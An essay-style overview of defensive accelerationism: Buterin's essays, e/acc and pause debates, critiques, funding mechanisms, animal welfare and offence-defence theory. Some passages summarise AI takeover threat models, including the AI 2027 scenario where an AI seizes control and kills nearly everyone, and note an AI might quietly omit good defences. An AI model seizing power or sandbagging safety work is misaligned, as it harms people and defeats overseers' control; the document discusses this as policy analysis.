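# Defensive accelerationism and its proposed use for animal welfare

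## Where the idea came from and what it is a response to

Defensive accelerationism, usually written d/acc, is a strategy for living with dangerous technology by speeding up the technologies that protect people, in forms that spread power instead of concentrating it. Its supporters offer it as an alternative both to advancing all technology as fast as possible and to slowing it all down. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, named the strategy in a November 2023 essay and revised it in a second essay in January 2025. Most of the discussion has concerned AI, pandemics and computer security. Whether the strategy could also protect animals has been explored less, although Buterin touched on animals in both essays.

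### The argument over the speed of AI

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit.

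The signatories of the pause letter wrote that they wanted to halt only the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general. They also asked policymakers to "dramatically accelerate" the building of institutions to govern AI. By September, when the six months ran out, the letter had more than 30,000 signatories, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). No leading laboratory had paused. In 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed that statement.

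The opposite camp was already called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022 to a mixture of applause and bafflement, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in *The New Atlantis*. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the people who worry about human extinction from AI come from that movement. Followers of e/acc hold that technical progress, including AI, should go as fast as possible with little or no steering.

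Two months after the announcement, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gave the view a theory based on physics. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture energy from its surroundings and use it up. In their theory, life does this well, intelligence does it better, and a capitalist economy, in which firms compete for resources, works as an intelligence on a larger scale. They conclude that people should help the process along, which they describe as following the "will of the universe". They also argue, more practically, that regulators see only part of a chaotic system and rely on simple models of it, that a hierarchy fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt, and that markets try many things at once and keep what works.

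The weak step in the argument is from what physics favours to what people ought to want. A reader illustrated this in a comment under the notes with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. But the distrust of central control does not depend on the thermodynamics, and Buterin shares much of it.

Marc Andreessen (2023) published the best-known accelerationist manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on 16 October 2023. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology companies. The manifesto argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology, and that only technology can last as a source because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. It also claims that free markets direct technology best and that technology can solve any material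 problem. On AI, it says that any slowdown "will cost lives" and calls the resulting deaths a form of murder. Its list of enemies includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a technology should wait until there is good reason to think it safe. Beff Jezos and bayeslord head its list of "patron saints".

Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus for the finding that the creators of a technology keep about 2 percent of the value it produces, while the rest flows to society. He concludes that innovation in a market is inherently philanthropic. But the figure describes only how people divide the benefits. It does not measure the harm to anyone outside the transaction, which is what his opponents were worried about.

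In November, OpenAI's directors dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Writing ten days after the dismissal, Buterin criticized the way a handful of directors had made a momentous decision on secret information and refused to explain it, while many observers saw the episode as a clash between caution and speed. He saw the same fault in many plans to save the world, which give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope that the group will use it well.

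### Buterin's two essays

Fortune (2023) presented Buterin's 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism*, as a reply to Andreessen, and it does begin with Andreessen's manifesto. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) then illustrates the disagreement with three drawings. The anti-technology drawing shows safety behind us and dystopia ahead, while the accelerationist one shows danger behind us and utopia ahead. Buterin's own drawing also shows danger behind us, but with several paths forward, some of which end badly.

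Vitalik Buterin agrees with much of what the accelerationists say. He thinks that the benefits of technology are enormous, that even a decade of delay is very harmful, and that regulators have been far too slow to approve drugs and vaccines. But he disagrees with them about which technologies to pursue. He thinks the profit motive alone will not lead people to choose the technologies that most reliably improve the world, and that AI calls for special care because it may produce minds more capable than ours. He is also uneasy about the enthusiasm for military technology among followers of e/acc. He argues that welcoming such technology without reservation requires believing that the strongest military power will nearly always be on the right side, now and in the future.

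His alternative takes its name from a letter with several meanings. The "d" stands for:

- *defensive*, because some technologies make it easier to harm others and some make it easier to protect oneself;
- *decentralised*, because the protection should not depend on a powerful central body;
- *democratic*, because communities also need tools for reaching decisions without opaque leaders;
- *differential*, because what matters is which technologies get ahead of which, an idea with an older history under the name of differential technology development.

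Defensive accelerationism is the view that technologies differ in how much they help people protect themselves or harm one another, and that the protective ones will not reliably arrive first without deliberate effort. On this view, people who build, fund and regulate technology should speed up the protective ones, in forms that do not give more power to a central authority, instead of trying to slow technical progress as a whole.

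In *d/acc*, published on 5 January 2025, Buterin (2025) returned to the subject with a fictional account of what success might look like. In 2042, a new virus is spreading. Monitoring of waste water and public data has stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time people download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise the virus, and within weeks any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Air filters have already cut transmission. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months. No government orders a lockdown. Buterin chose the numbers so that the story would end well, but it shows the kind of world he has in mind more clearly than the definition does.

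The follow-up also widened the idea to include technologies that help people thrive as well as survive. Buterin argued that the same science often serves both aims. Cheap medical imaging, for example, could help treat disease and also help connect brains with computers. Critics from the field of AI safety objected that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defences, and someone has to slow the dangerous work too. Buterin called this the most compelling objection he had met and accepted part of it. He proposed legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, a "soft pause", meaning the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment.

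### Who took it up

Some defensive accelerationist work began before the term existed. In 2021 a large windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, paid for two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief responded to the Covid crisis and later built up medical research in India. Balvi funds vaccines, cheap rapid tests, masks and the early detection of epidemics, and insists that the projects it supports be open source. Buterin cited both organisations as examples of defence against disease.

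The first sizeable event under the new name was "d/acc Discovery Day", held in autumn 2024 at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference. Speakers came from biology, physical infrastructure, computer security, the defence of public information and neurotechnology. Buterin was delighted that people from such distant fields were interested in one another's work, and wrote that this alone showed the value of the idea. Their interest shows that the idea can bring a coalition together, but not whether the coalition's tools protect anyone.

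Investors picked up the idea under a different spelling. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people find co-founders and start businesses, set up a programme called "def/acc at EF". 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, pointed listeners to the programme in the introduction to a 2024 podcast interview with Buterin. The spelling "def/acc" refers to defence but not to decentralisation or democracy, so a company can use the label without adopting Buterin's whole programme. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, responded to Buterin's first essay two days after it appeared. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) praised the essay for combining ideas that people usually treat as opposed, such as going faster and being safer.

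As the d/acc label became popular, some people used it more loosely. By January 2025 Buterin was complaining that some people who called themselves d/acc openly described their focus as "OFFENSE", and that many enthusiasts of decentralised AI paid too little attention to defence.

His own position has moved as well. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Buterin backed slowing the race to build AI data centres. On 28 November, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin disagreed with Scott Alexander, an essayist he has admired since his teens. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the proposal that people who believe their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave it and explain their fears to governments and the press. Alexander opposes this and wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the more responsible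 companies race ahead, build very powerful AI before anyone else, and use their lead to make it safe.

Buterin replied that plan C is much the same as the openly nationalist plan to win the race. In both, a group convinced of its own goodness speeds up so that worse people do not get there first. He said he had only "medium confidence" in his views. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that his alternative includes wider defensive capacity and broader access to open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. A second EconoTimes report, *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), adds cryptographic checks and international oversight. Over three years, Buterin has become more willing to slow AI down, while his distrust of concentrated power has hardly changed.

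### Why animals come into it

Near the end of the 2023 essay, in a passage defending humanity against its critics, Buterin remarked in one sentence that the next century may bring widely available meat made without animals, which would end what he called "the largest moral catastrophe that human beings can justly be blamed for today". In the 2025 essay, he listed a better ability to keep "vulnerable animals, plants and people out of harm's way" among the aims of d/acc.

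Someone might put it so strongly because of the number of animals involved. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for meat each year, according to the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations agency that collects farm statistics. Roughly nine in ten are chickens. The total leaves out most of the male chicks of egg-laying breeds, which hatcheries kill soon after they hatch.

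Fish are harder to count because governments record catches by weight. Researchers have to divide the tonnage of each species by the likely weight of one fish, which leaves a wide margin of error. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke (2024) used this method in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually from 2000 to 2019* and estimated that 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish were caught each year. Many of these are made into fishmeal and oil, some of which is fed to farmed animals. For farmed fish, Mood and colleagues (2023) estimated that producers killed between 78 and 171 billion in 2019, about nine times as many as in 1990. Even the low estimate for wild fish is more than ten times the number of land animals.

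Technical progress made farming on this scale possible. Chickens kept indoors developed weak legs from lack of sunlight until the 1920s, when farmers learned to add vitamin D to the feed and could keep flocks inside all year. Antibiotics, which farmers began mixing into feed around 1950, made animals grow faster and helped control disease in crowded sheds. Breeding also made chickens much heavier. When Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a 1957 strain and a 2005 commercial strain on the same feed, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms on average at eight weeks and the 2005 birds about 4.2.

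Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices, and by that measure the modern meat chicken is a success because it gave billions of people cheap protein. But the price doesn't reflect the harm to the birds, which includes lameness and life in a crowded shed. In this case, faster technological progress did not by itself protect the animals, which fits Buterin's claim that the direction of progress matters. It is less clear that his remedy would work for animals. A chicken can't buy a mask or vote for cleaner air, as a person who fears a virus can, so it depends for any protection on people, including those who profit from keeping it.

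## What defensive accelerationism claims

Buterin has never laid out his case as a formal argument, but his essays and interviews contain one. It goes roughly like this:

1. Technology has done far more good than harm overall, so delaying it is costly.
2. Some technologies make it easier to harm people and others make it easier to protect them, and people can change the mix.
3. Free societies do well where defence is easy and badly where it is hard.
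4. Central control is itself a source of danger.
5. A general slowdown will not last, because whoever cheats gets ahead.
6. So people should speed up protective technologies, in forms that do not depend on a central authority.

The last claim follows from the first five only if protective technologies can arrive in time and work without anyone in overall charge. Much of the serious criticism concerns these two conditions.

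### Progress and its direction

Buterin's main evidence for the benefits of technology is a chart of life expectancy over the last century. The world wars and the Spanish flu are visible on it, but improvements in food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them. He also argues that delaying technology leads to deaths, and that medical ethicists too often treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic.

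However, a good average does not show that the next technology will be good. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone can accept every point on the chart. Buterin grants this, and compares the arrival of AI to humans surpassing monkeys rather than to the telephone or the printing press. So the record is a reason to presume that ordinary technologies will be good, but it is little evidence about AI. Nielsen adds that some of the greatest progress, such as voting and civil rights, came from new social ideas. The chart also covers only people, and leaves out the animals that the same advances brought into crowded sheds.

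Buterin cites environmental problems as evidence that people can steer technology. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that damaged it. Solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about climate change drew in engineers, companies and public money. Buterin concludes that new technology often fixes the problems caused by the previous generation of technology, but only when people set out to fix them.

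In all of these cases, the damage came first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, raised this problem in a comment under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead of harmful AI, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared. He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down risky virus research or invest heavily in defences.

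Buterin can answer that the neglect is a choice, which is why he wants a movement to change it. That answer is reasonable for problems like smog, where a society can learn from the first disaster, but much weaker for a threat that might leave no survivors. Protective technologies are also hard to tell from harmful ones, since most can serve both purposes.

### Freedom and control

The claim about free societies rests on examples from geography. Mountains helped Switzerland keep its independence and local self-government, even when Nazi-held territory surrounded it. Mountains also protected the peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, from the states in the valleys. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, Buterin added the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between sea powers and land powers. People on an island that is hard to invade can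 value trade and openness, while people on the Mongolian steppe, with no barrier to stop a raid, had to conquer or be conquered. Buterin expects general fighting where attack is easy, followed by rule by the strongest.

These examples are suggestive, but he picked them to illustrate the point. The interview includes the British Empire among the open, freedom-loving sea powers. The sea protected Britain from invasion, but it also carried the soldiers who helped Britain rule a large part of the world. A castle also favours defence, and it can protect a lord from the people he exploits. Buterin anticipates this objection and says he wants defence like Switzerland's, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". He thereby concedes that easy defence alone does not make a society free; it also matters who controls the defences.

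A defensive advantage from technology doesn't last as long as one from a natural barrier such as a mountain range. The interview's introduction mentions the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who helped cities build better walls. The walls reduced the toll of invasions until attackers developed better siege weapons.

Buterin uses Covid to illustrate the dangers of central control. Several governments had paid for experiments that made viruses more dangerous, and such work may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Compulsory distancing and vaccination produced a political backlash that he thinks could last for decades. The origin of the virus remains disputed, so the other two examples are stronger evidence.

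Buterin expects AI to make central control more dangerous. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom refused to carry out orders. A ruler with robot soldiers and AI to interpret surveillance would need far fewer people. OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees in 2023, and he fears that a political elite of the same size could run a country.

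Buterin also asked people on social media whether they would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have it delayed by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. But as Nielsen points out, Buterin's followers are likely to dislike central control already, since he co-founded a decentralised currency. The polls are therefore weak evidence of what the public thinks. Buterin made a better argument in the interview with Wiblin, where he said that many people might accept a world government run by their own country, but few would accept one run by a major power chosen by lottery.

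A critic can reply that without a central authority, nobody can stop the strongest player from pulling ahead. Buterin partly agrees. Some opponents of central control want many companies to build AIs so that none dominates, but he doubts that this balance would last. Ethereum sought a similar balance among the programs that run its network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only because people worked to reduce it. Self-improving superintelligent AIs might leave no time for such a correction. Nielsen is also sceptical that many AI companies would stay in balance, because information industries tend to produce one winner or a few.

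Buterin has since looked for ways to prevent the concentration of power without strengthening governments. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* summarises an essay in which he names three centres of power: the state, corporations and an uncontrolled civil society. People want the progress each brings but fear any of them becoming too strong. He proposes "adversarial interoperability", which means building products that work with a dominant company's product without its permission, so that users can leave more easily. This approach suits social networks and app stores better than an AI laboratory that keeps its best model to itself.

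### Slowing down or building defences

Buterin opposes a general slowdown partly because he thinks delay does harm and partly because he expects cheating. Unless a government has total control, he argues, whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing will overtake those who stop. He accepts that restraint can work for a time and in some areas, citing nuclear non-proliferation and European food, which he considers healthier than American food. But he says such strategies "cannot work forever".

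Nielsen disagrees in part. He thinks humans are good at giving up or restricting harmful technologies even when profitable industries depend on them, as they did with asbestos, the pesticide DDT and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

The reward for cheating is much larger with AI. A company that keeps making a banned insulation material can earn some money. Buterin said in the 2024 interview that a company that built an AI just short of the dangerous kind could earn trillions of dollars, and a country might be able to take over the world with it. Stopping everyone would require something close to a global government. He worries that such a body would go on to ban other things, including genetic engineering to raise human intelligence, which he supports.

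A year later, he was more willing to slow down the most advanced AI. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in 10 years than in 3, and less risky still in 30. He favoured a treaty on the most advanced hardware, with no exemption for armed forces. This is in tension with his argument about cheating, because the temptation to cheat is greatest for this technology. He answers that tools for securing hardware would also help inspectors check compliance. If he is right, defensive research could reduce some of the instability of a slowdown.

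He calls his positive proposal "armor the sheep", as opposed to "hunt down all the wolves". Part of its appeal is that it requires less agreement about who the wolves are. Secure computers reduce the need for governments to pursue every hacker across borders, and getting vaccines quickly reduces the reason to punish people for spreading a disease.

Kokotajlo would also prefer armour where it is available, but he points out that it often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would be impractical. Buterin had already conceded in 2023 that nobody wants to live in literal body armour. The two disagree mainly about AI, because Kokotajlo thinks the most powerful AIs must be trustworthy, whatever defences everyone else has.

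Their exchange concerned *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 takes control and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences do not improve. If the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters. He said the defence would succeed only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control ran physical security, the AI could not hack all the defences at once, and it did not persuade people to stop defending themselves.

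Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that AIs would design those defences. In the scenario, the best AIs belong to one coalition, which could do the job badly. Kokotajlo thought that even a six-month lead might be too much for the defenders to overcome, and said he would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of one another. Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, was more optimistic because physical infrastructure takes years to build, so a six-month delay matters less. He added that a company could ask human experts to list the best defences, then look for good ideas that its AI had suspiciously missed.

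Defensive accelerationism depends mainly on how far ahead the leading AI gets, and Buterin says that defence is unrealistic when one developer is far ahead of all the others. His strategy therefore requires AI capabilities to spread fairly widely, although that also gives them to more people who could use them to do harm. He does not conclude that open source makes it good to speed up the most advanced AI.

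### What happens when one element is missing

Buterin tests the position by considering what would go wrong if each element were removed. He argues that pursuing decentralised acceleration without defence may avoid a dictatorship by the particular group people fear, but attack would remain easy. There would be a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in power permanently. Spreading AI widely also would not by itself stop AIs from displacing humans as a whole.

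People who want defence but don't mind central control may end up with something like the "freedom tag", a hypothetical scheme in which everyone wears a device that constantly uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin objects that the people at the centre can themselves cause the disaster. He sees a milder form of the same mistake in biotechnology companies that resist public scrutiny of food and vaccines. He has a similar complaint about plan C, in which the more responsible AI companies race ahead. According to EconoTimes, he expected that if several of them tried it, each would see the others as a threat, which would produce an arms race.

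Without acceleration, defensive accelerationism would combine decentralised defence with slower technical progress or a shrinking economy. Buterin repeats his objections to this, that delay does harm and that those who cheat gain an advantage.

The comparison shows why he wants all three elements, but it gives no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. For instance, publishing the instructions for a vaccine makes its production less centralised, but some of the same knowledge might help a person design a virus. A power to pause the world's computers for safety would need some central mechanism, however widely its designers shared the keys. People who call themselves defensive accelerationists could reach opposite conclusions about such cases, depending on whether they value defence or decentralisation most.

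### The four fields of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into four fields. In the world of atoms, physical defence protects against large threats such as tanks, and biological defence against small ones such as viruses. In the world of bits, cyber defence deals with attacks where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, and information defence deals with those where agreement is harder.

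In physical defence, he is more interested in resilience than in weapons. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than blast or radiation, so he wants homes and villages to produce their own power and food, and perhaps even vaccines. His model is Starlink, the satellite network that kept Ukraine online when ground connections failed. Starlink is an odd model for decentralisation because a single company, SpaceX, owns it. Solar panels raise a similar difficulty, since a household can use them without a grid but making them takes a large industry.

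Buterin's reasoning is easiest to follow in numbers when he discusses biological defence. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other person. As a rough guess, Buterin says cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the airways' immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these reductions come to a factor of 18. Each person with measles usually infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so the three measures would bring that number to about one or lower. The calculation works only if nearly everyone uses all three.

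Cyber defence covers cases where the attacker is obvious, such as a thief who breaks into someone's digital wallet. The tools include web browsers that keep each program away from the user's other files, and secure chips in phones. Buterin also strongly emphasises zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A person could use one to prove that they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are.

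Information defence deals with scams, deepfakes and misinformation, where people often disagree about who is lying. Buterin told Wiblin in their interview that some Bitcoin enthusiasts call Ethereum a scam and him a scammer. He therefore distrusts any authority that decides what is true for everyone. He prefers systems such as Community Notes on the social network X, which displays a correction when users from different political camps approve of it. He also favours prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices reflect what they jointly expect.

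### Surviving, thriving and merging with AI

Some of Buterin's examples did not fit the word "defence", and he admitted in 2023 that he could be accused of shoehorning them in. Pol.is, for example, a tool that finds points of agreement between groups that otherwise disagree, helps well-meaning people reach a decision but does not protect them from an attacker. In 2025 he addressed this problem by adding a third axis to his chart, from "survive" to "thrive".

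In Buterin's account, the two ends share much more science than medical imaging. Viruses that persist in the body may explain Long Covid and possibly Alzheimer's disease, so research on one pandemic could also help against ageing. Solar panels and batteries promote economic growth and also supply power when the grid fails. This overlap has a practical advantage, since a product with everyday customers can sell before an emergency happens. But the new axis also broadens the category, because fewer useful technologies fall outside it once growth and longer life count.

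The widest extension is his plan for superintelligence, which has three steps:

- In the near term, developers build AI as a tool and not as a highly autonomous agent.
- Virtual reality, wristbands that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces then tighten the feedback between people and AI.
- Eventually, the superintelligence is a close combination of humans and machines, possibly including human minds running on computers.

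Buterin wants this because he doubts ordinary humans could keep control of a separate superintelligence. He compares the superintelligence to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. Given enough time to talk, the adult could probably persuade the child to sign a paper granting the adult freedom. Even a kind superintelligence might leave humans living as its pets.

Nielsen found this plausible but thought it needed more work. Chess computers play far better than any human but show no sign of taking over the world championship. The analogy is limited, because a chess program has no aims outside the game. Buterin also sees dangers in his own plan. Brain-computer interfaces can read from and write to people's minds, so he wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead their development.

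Buterin still holds the basic view. In February he warned against "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs (ForkLog, *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, 2026). *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom. But the market has moved toward more autonomous AI, and agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

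### Who pays for protection

Much protective technology is a public good, meaning that it benefits a large group, including people who pay nothing towards it. Someone who funds early warning of epidemics protects millions of strangers, each of whom has a reason to let somebody else pay. Nielsen points out that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, because others would then have had more reason to invest.

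Decentralisation makes the problem harder, because a company that controls a product can charge for access to it, and Buterin wants products that no single party controls. He acknowledges that this hinders many business models and that the leading projects in most of his fields are still proprietary. In the 2024 interview he complained that many useful defences against disease were not being put in place, even though they would need no coercion and at most $5 billion of government money.

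One of his answers is quadratic funding, a method he helped develop for topping up small donations from a shared pool. The organisers take the square root of each donation, add up the roots and square the sum to get the project's total funding. The pool pays the difference between that total and what the donors gave. If nine people give $4 each, each square root is 2, the nine roots add up to 18, and 18 squared is 324. The donors gave $36, so the pool adds $288. If one person gives the whole $36, squaring the root gives $36 again, so the pool adds nothing.

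The formula rewards broad support because people give too little to projects whose benefits they share with others. If nine people benefit equally from a project, each receives only a ninth of the benefit from any extra dollar they give. Under quadratic funding, when one of the nine gives slightly more, the project's total rises by about nine times as much, which makes up for the eight-ninths of the benefit that goes to the others. In practice the pool is often too small to pay the top-ups in full, so organisers reduce them all in proportion.

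Cheating is a serious problem for the method. A donor who splits $36 among 36 false names would bring the project's total to $1,296, so organisers need proof that the donors are different people, which zero-knowledge proofs of citizenship could provide.

The method also can't account for harm. In one round of Gitcoin Grants, which uses quadratic funding to support projects around Ethereum, some of the largest sums went to Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked. Buterin observed that a neutral system of this kind would fund both sides of a war. For the next round, he proposed letting people pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated it. He took this as a sign that decentralised groups are much worse at punishing than at rewarding, which is another reason to prefer defences that don't require them to decide whom to punish.

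Quadratic funding can also favor applications that people see every day, while the obscure software those applications depend on gets nothing. Deep funding, Buterin's later proposal, tries to trace credit back to these less visible contributors. It avoids asking people what a project is worth to humanity, because they answer such questions badly. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 whether the money would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

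In deep funding, jurors instead judge which of two projects contributed more to a particular result, and by how much. Each juror makes only a small random sample of these comparisons. Anyone can enter an AI model that estimates the rest, and the organisers combine the models in the proportions that best match the jurors' answers. The combined estimates show how much of the credit for each project belongs to the projects it was built on.

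Both methods divide money that someone has already put into a pool. They don't add money to it or change what investors earn from building something dangerous. Nielsen's main economic question was how to make safety more profitable relative to everything else, and better ways of distributing grants are only a small part of the answer.

### Doubts about the position as a whole

Nielsen liked the first essay, but a day after publishing his notes he added his one major concern, which is that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. He wrote that defensive accelerationism seems very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he considers it a good start, but it offers no way to avoid discovering them, and he suspects that ignorance is the only protection.

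Buterin later addressed a related idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world". Discussions of it often assume that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could keep everyone safe. Buterin replied that this approach cannot work in a world without such a power, and that a hostile AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. These are good reasons to fear that approach, but they do not show that defences would protect people from a technology that makes catastrophe easy to cause.

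Nielsen also doubts that open technology spreads power as widely as Buterin hopes. Anyone may legally modify an open-source browser, but very few people have the skill and time, so everyone else uses what the toolmakers provide. A capable AI could make the changes for them, though Nielsen points out that specifying exactly what one wants is also a skill. Publishing a design helps even less for those who cannot use the tool at all, such as young children or animals.

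The culture of defensive accelerationism may also not last. It asks people to choose protective projects and to admire others who do the same. That can work in a small community whose members know one another. It is less likely to work for a century if offensive technology pays better, because later generations will be drawn to the money without having known the founders. Markets have lasted partly because they reward the people who take part in them. Buterin's interest in funding and legal liability suggests that he doesn't want to rely on culture alone, but neither yet operates on a scale close to that of commercial investment in AI.

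Defensive accelerationism is also a slogan. Nielsen noticed that visions of the future need a good label to survive, and that the label tends to attract a tribe, which is "often the enemy of good thought". Near the end of the 2023 essay, Buterin tells groups including effective accelerationists, libertarians and public health advocates that his idea fits what they already believe. This is a good way to build a coalition, but its members may agree on little beyond the name. A libertarian who joined because they distrust governments could easily reject an international treaty on computer hardware.

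A 2023 commentary in Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, described the idea as a rebranding of the left-wing libertarianism already common around Ethereum. Enthusiasm from that community is therefore weak evidence for the idea, though its origins don't make it wrong. Nielsen did not share this political objection but could not see how the idea applied to particular companies or to inequalities of wealth.

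## What makes a technology defensive

Defensive accelerationism is useful as a guide only if people can tell which technologies are defensive. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin says technologies favour attack if they make it easier to do things to people "that go against their interests, that they feel the need to react to". This broad test covers fraud and slander as well as invasion. But it works badly for infants and animals, because it depends on victims noticing the harm and being able to respond to it.

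Researchers in international relations use a more exact idea, the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to do harm with the available technology compared with how hard it is to prevent that harm. Garfinkel and Dafoe explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that each balance applies to a particular aim, form of conflict and set of opponents. For example, stealing a power company's files may be much easier than shutting down its power stations. Buterin told Wiblin that strong defence in some areas can compensate for strong attack in others. That may have been true of different kinds of warfare, but it is hard to see how it could be true of computers and disease, since better computer security does not stop influenza.

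A technology is defensive, in the sense that matters for Buterin's strategy, if it helps protectors more than attackers once both can use it. Neither good intentions nor a head start makes it defensive, though a head start can save many lives while it lasts. The makers of bulletproof vests, for example, want to protect the people who wear them, and if the police get vests a year before bank robbers do, the police have an advantage for that year. Once the robbers have vests too, the public is safer only if the vests help the police more than they help the robbers.

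### An idea from the study of war

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the classic work on the balance between offence and defence in 1978. He described the security dilemma, in which a state that arms itself for safety makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. The dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack. Fearon notes in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) that Jervis also argued war is more likely when states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state that builds a wall alarms its neighbours less than one that builds tanks, even if it wants the tanks only for defence.

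Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, lists ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely. One is that it rewards striking first. Suppose a surprise attack would turn a state's 1-to-2 disadvantage in forces into a 2-to-1 advantage. If conquest takes an advantage of 3 to 1, the attack achieves little, but if 1.5 to 1 is enough, it could win the war. States behave the same way when they only believe that conquest is easy, and Van Evera thinks this belief is more common than easy conquest itself.

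He suggests measuring the balance by either the chance that an aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources or the advantage in resources it would need for a given chance of success. By either measure, he writes, attack is almost never easier than defence. When he calls a period "offense dominant", he means only that attack was easier than usual. The phrase is now common in writing about AI, where it can mean either that attackers are gaining ground or that they are already ahead.

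*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* summarises the case of critics who find the offense-defense balance unclear, too complex and impossible to measure. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) replied to such critics in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defining the balance as the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If an attacker must spend $3 million on forces to take territory from a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. They argued that critics had exaggerated the difficulty of measuring it. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still asked whether a meaningful balance exists.

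The objection is more serious for AI than for tanks. Historians can at least study who won past wars, but nobody can observe the resources needed to stop an engineered pandemic that hasn't happened. Estimates are more credible for narrow tasks that people can repeat many times, such as finding flaws in a particular program.

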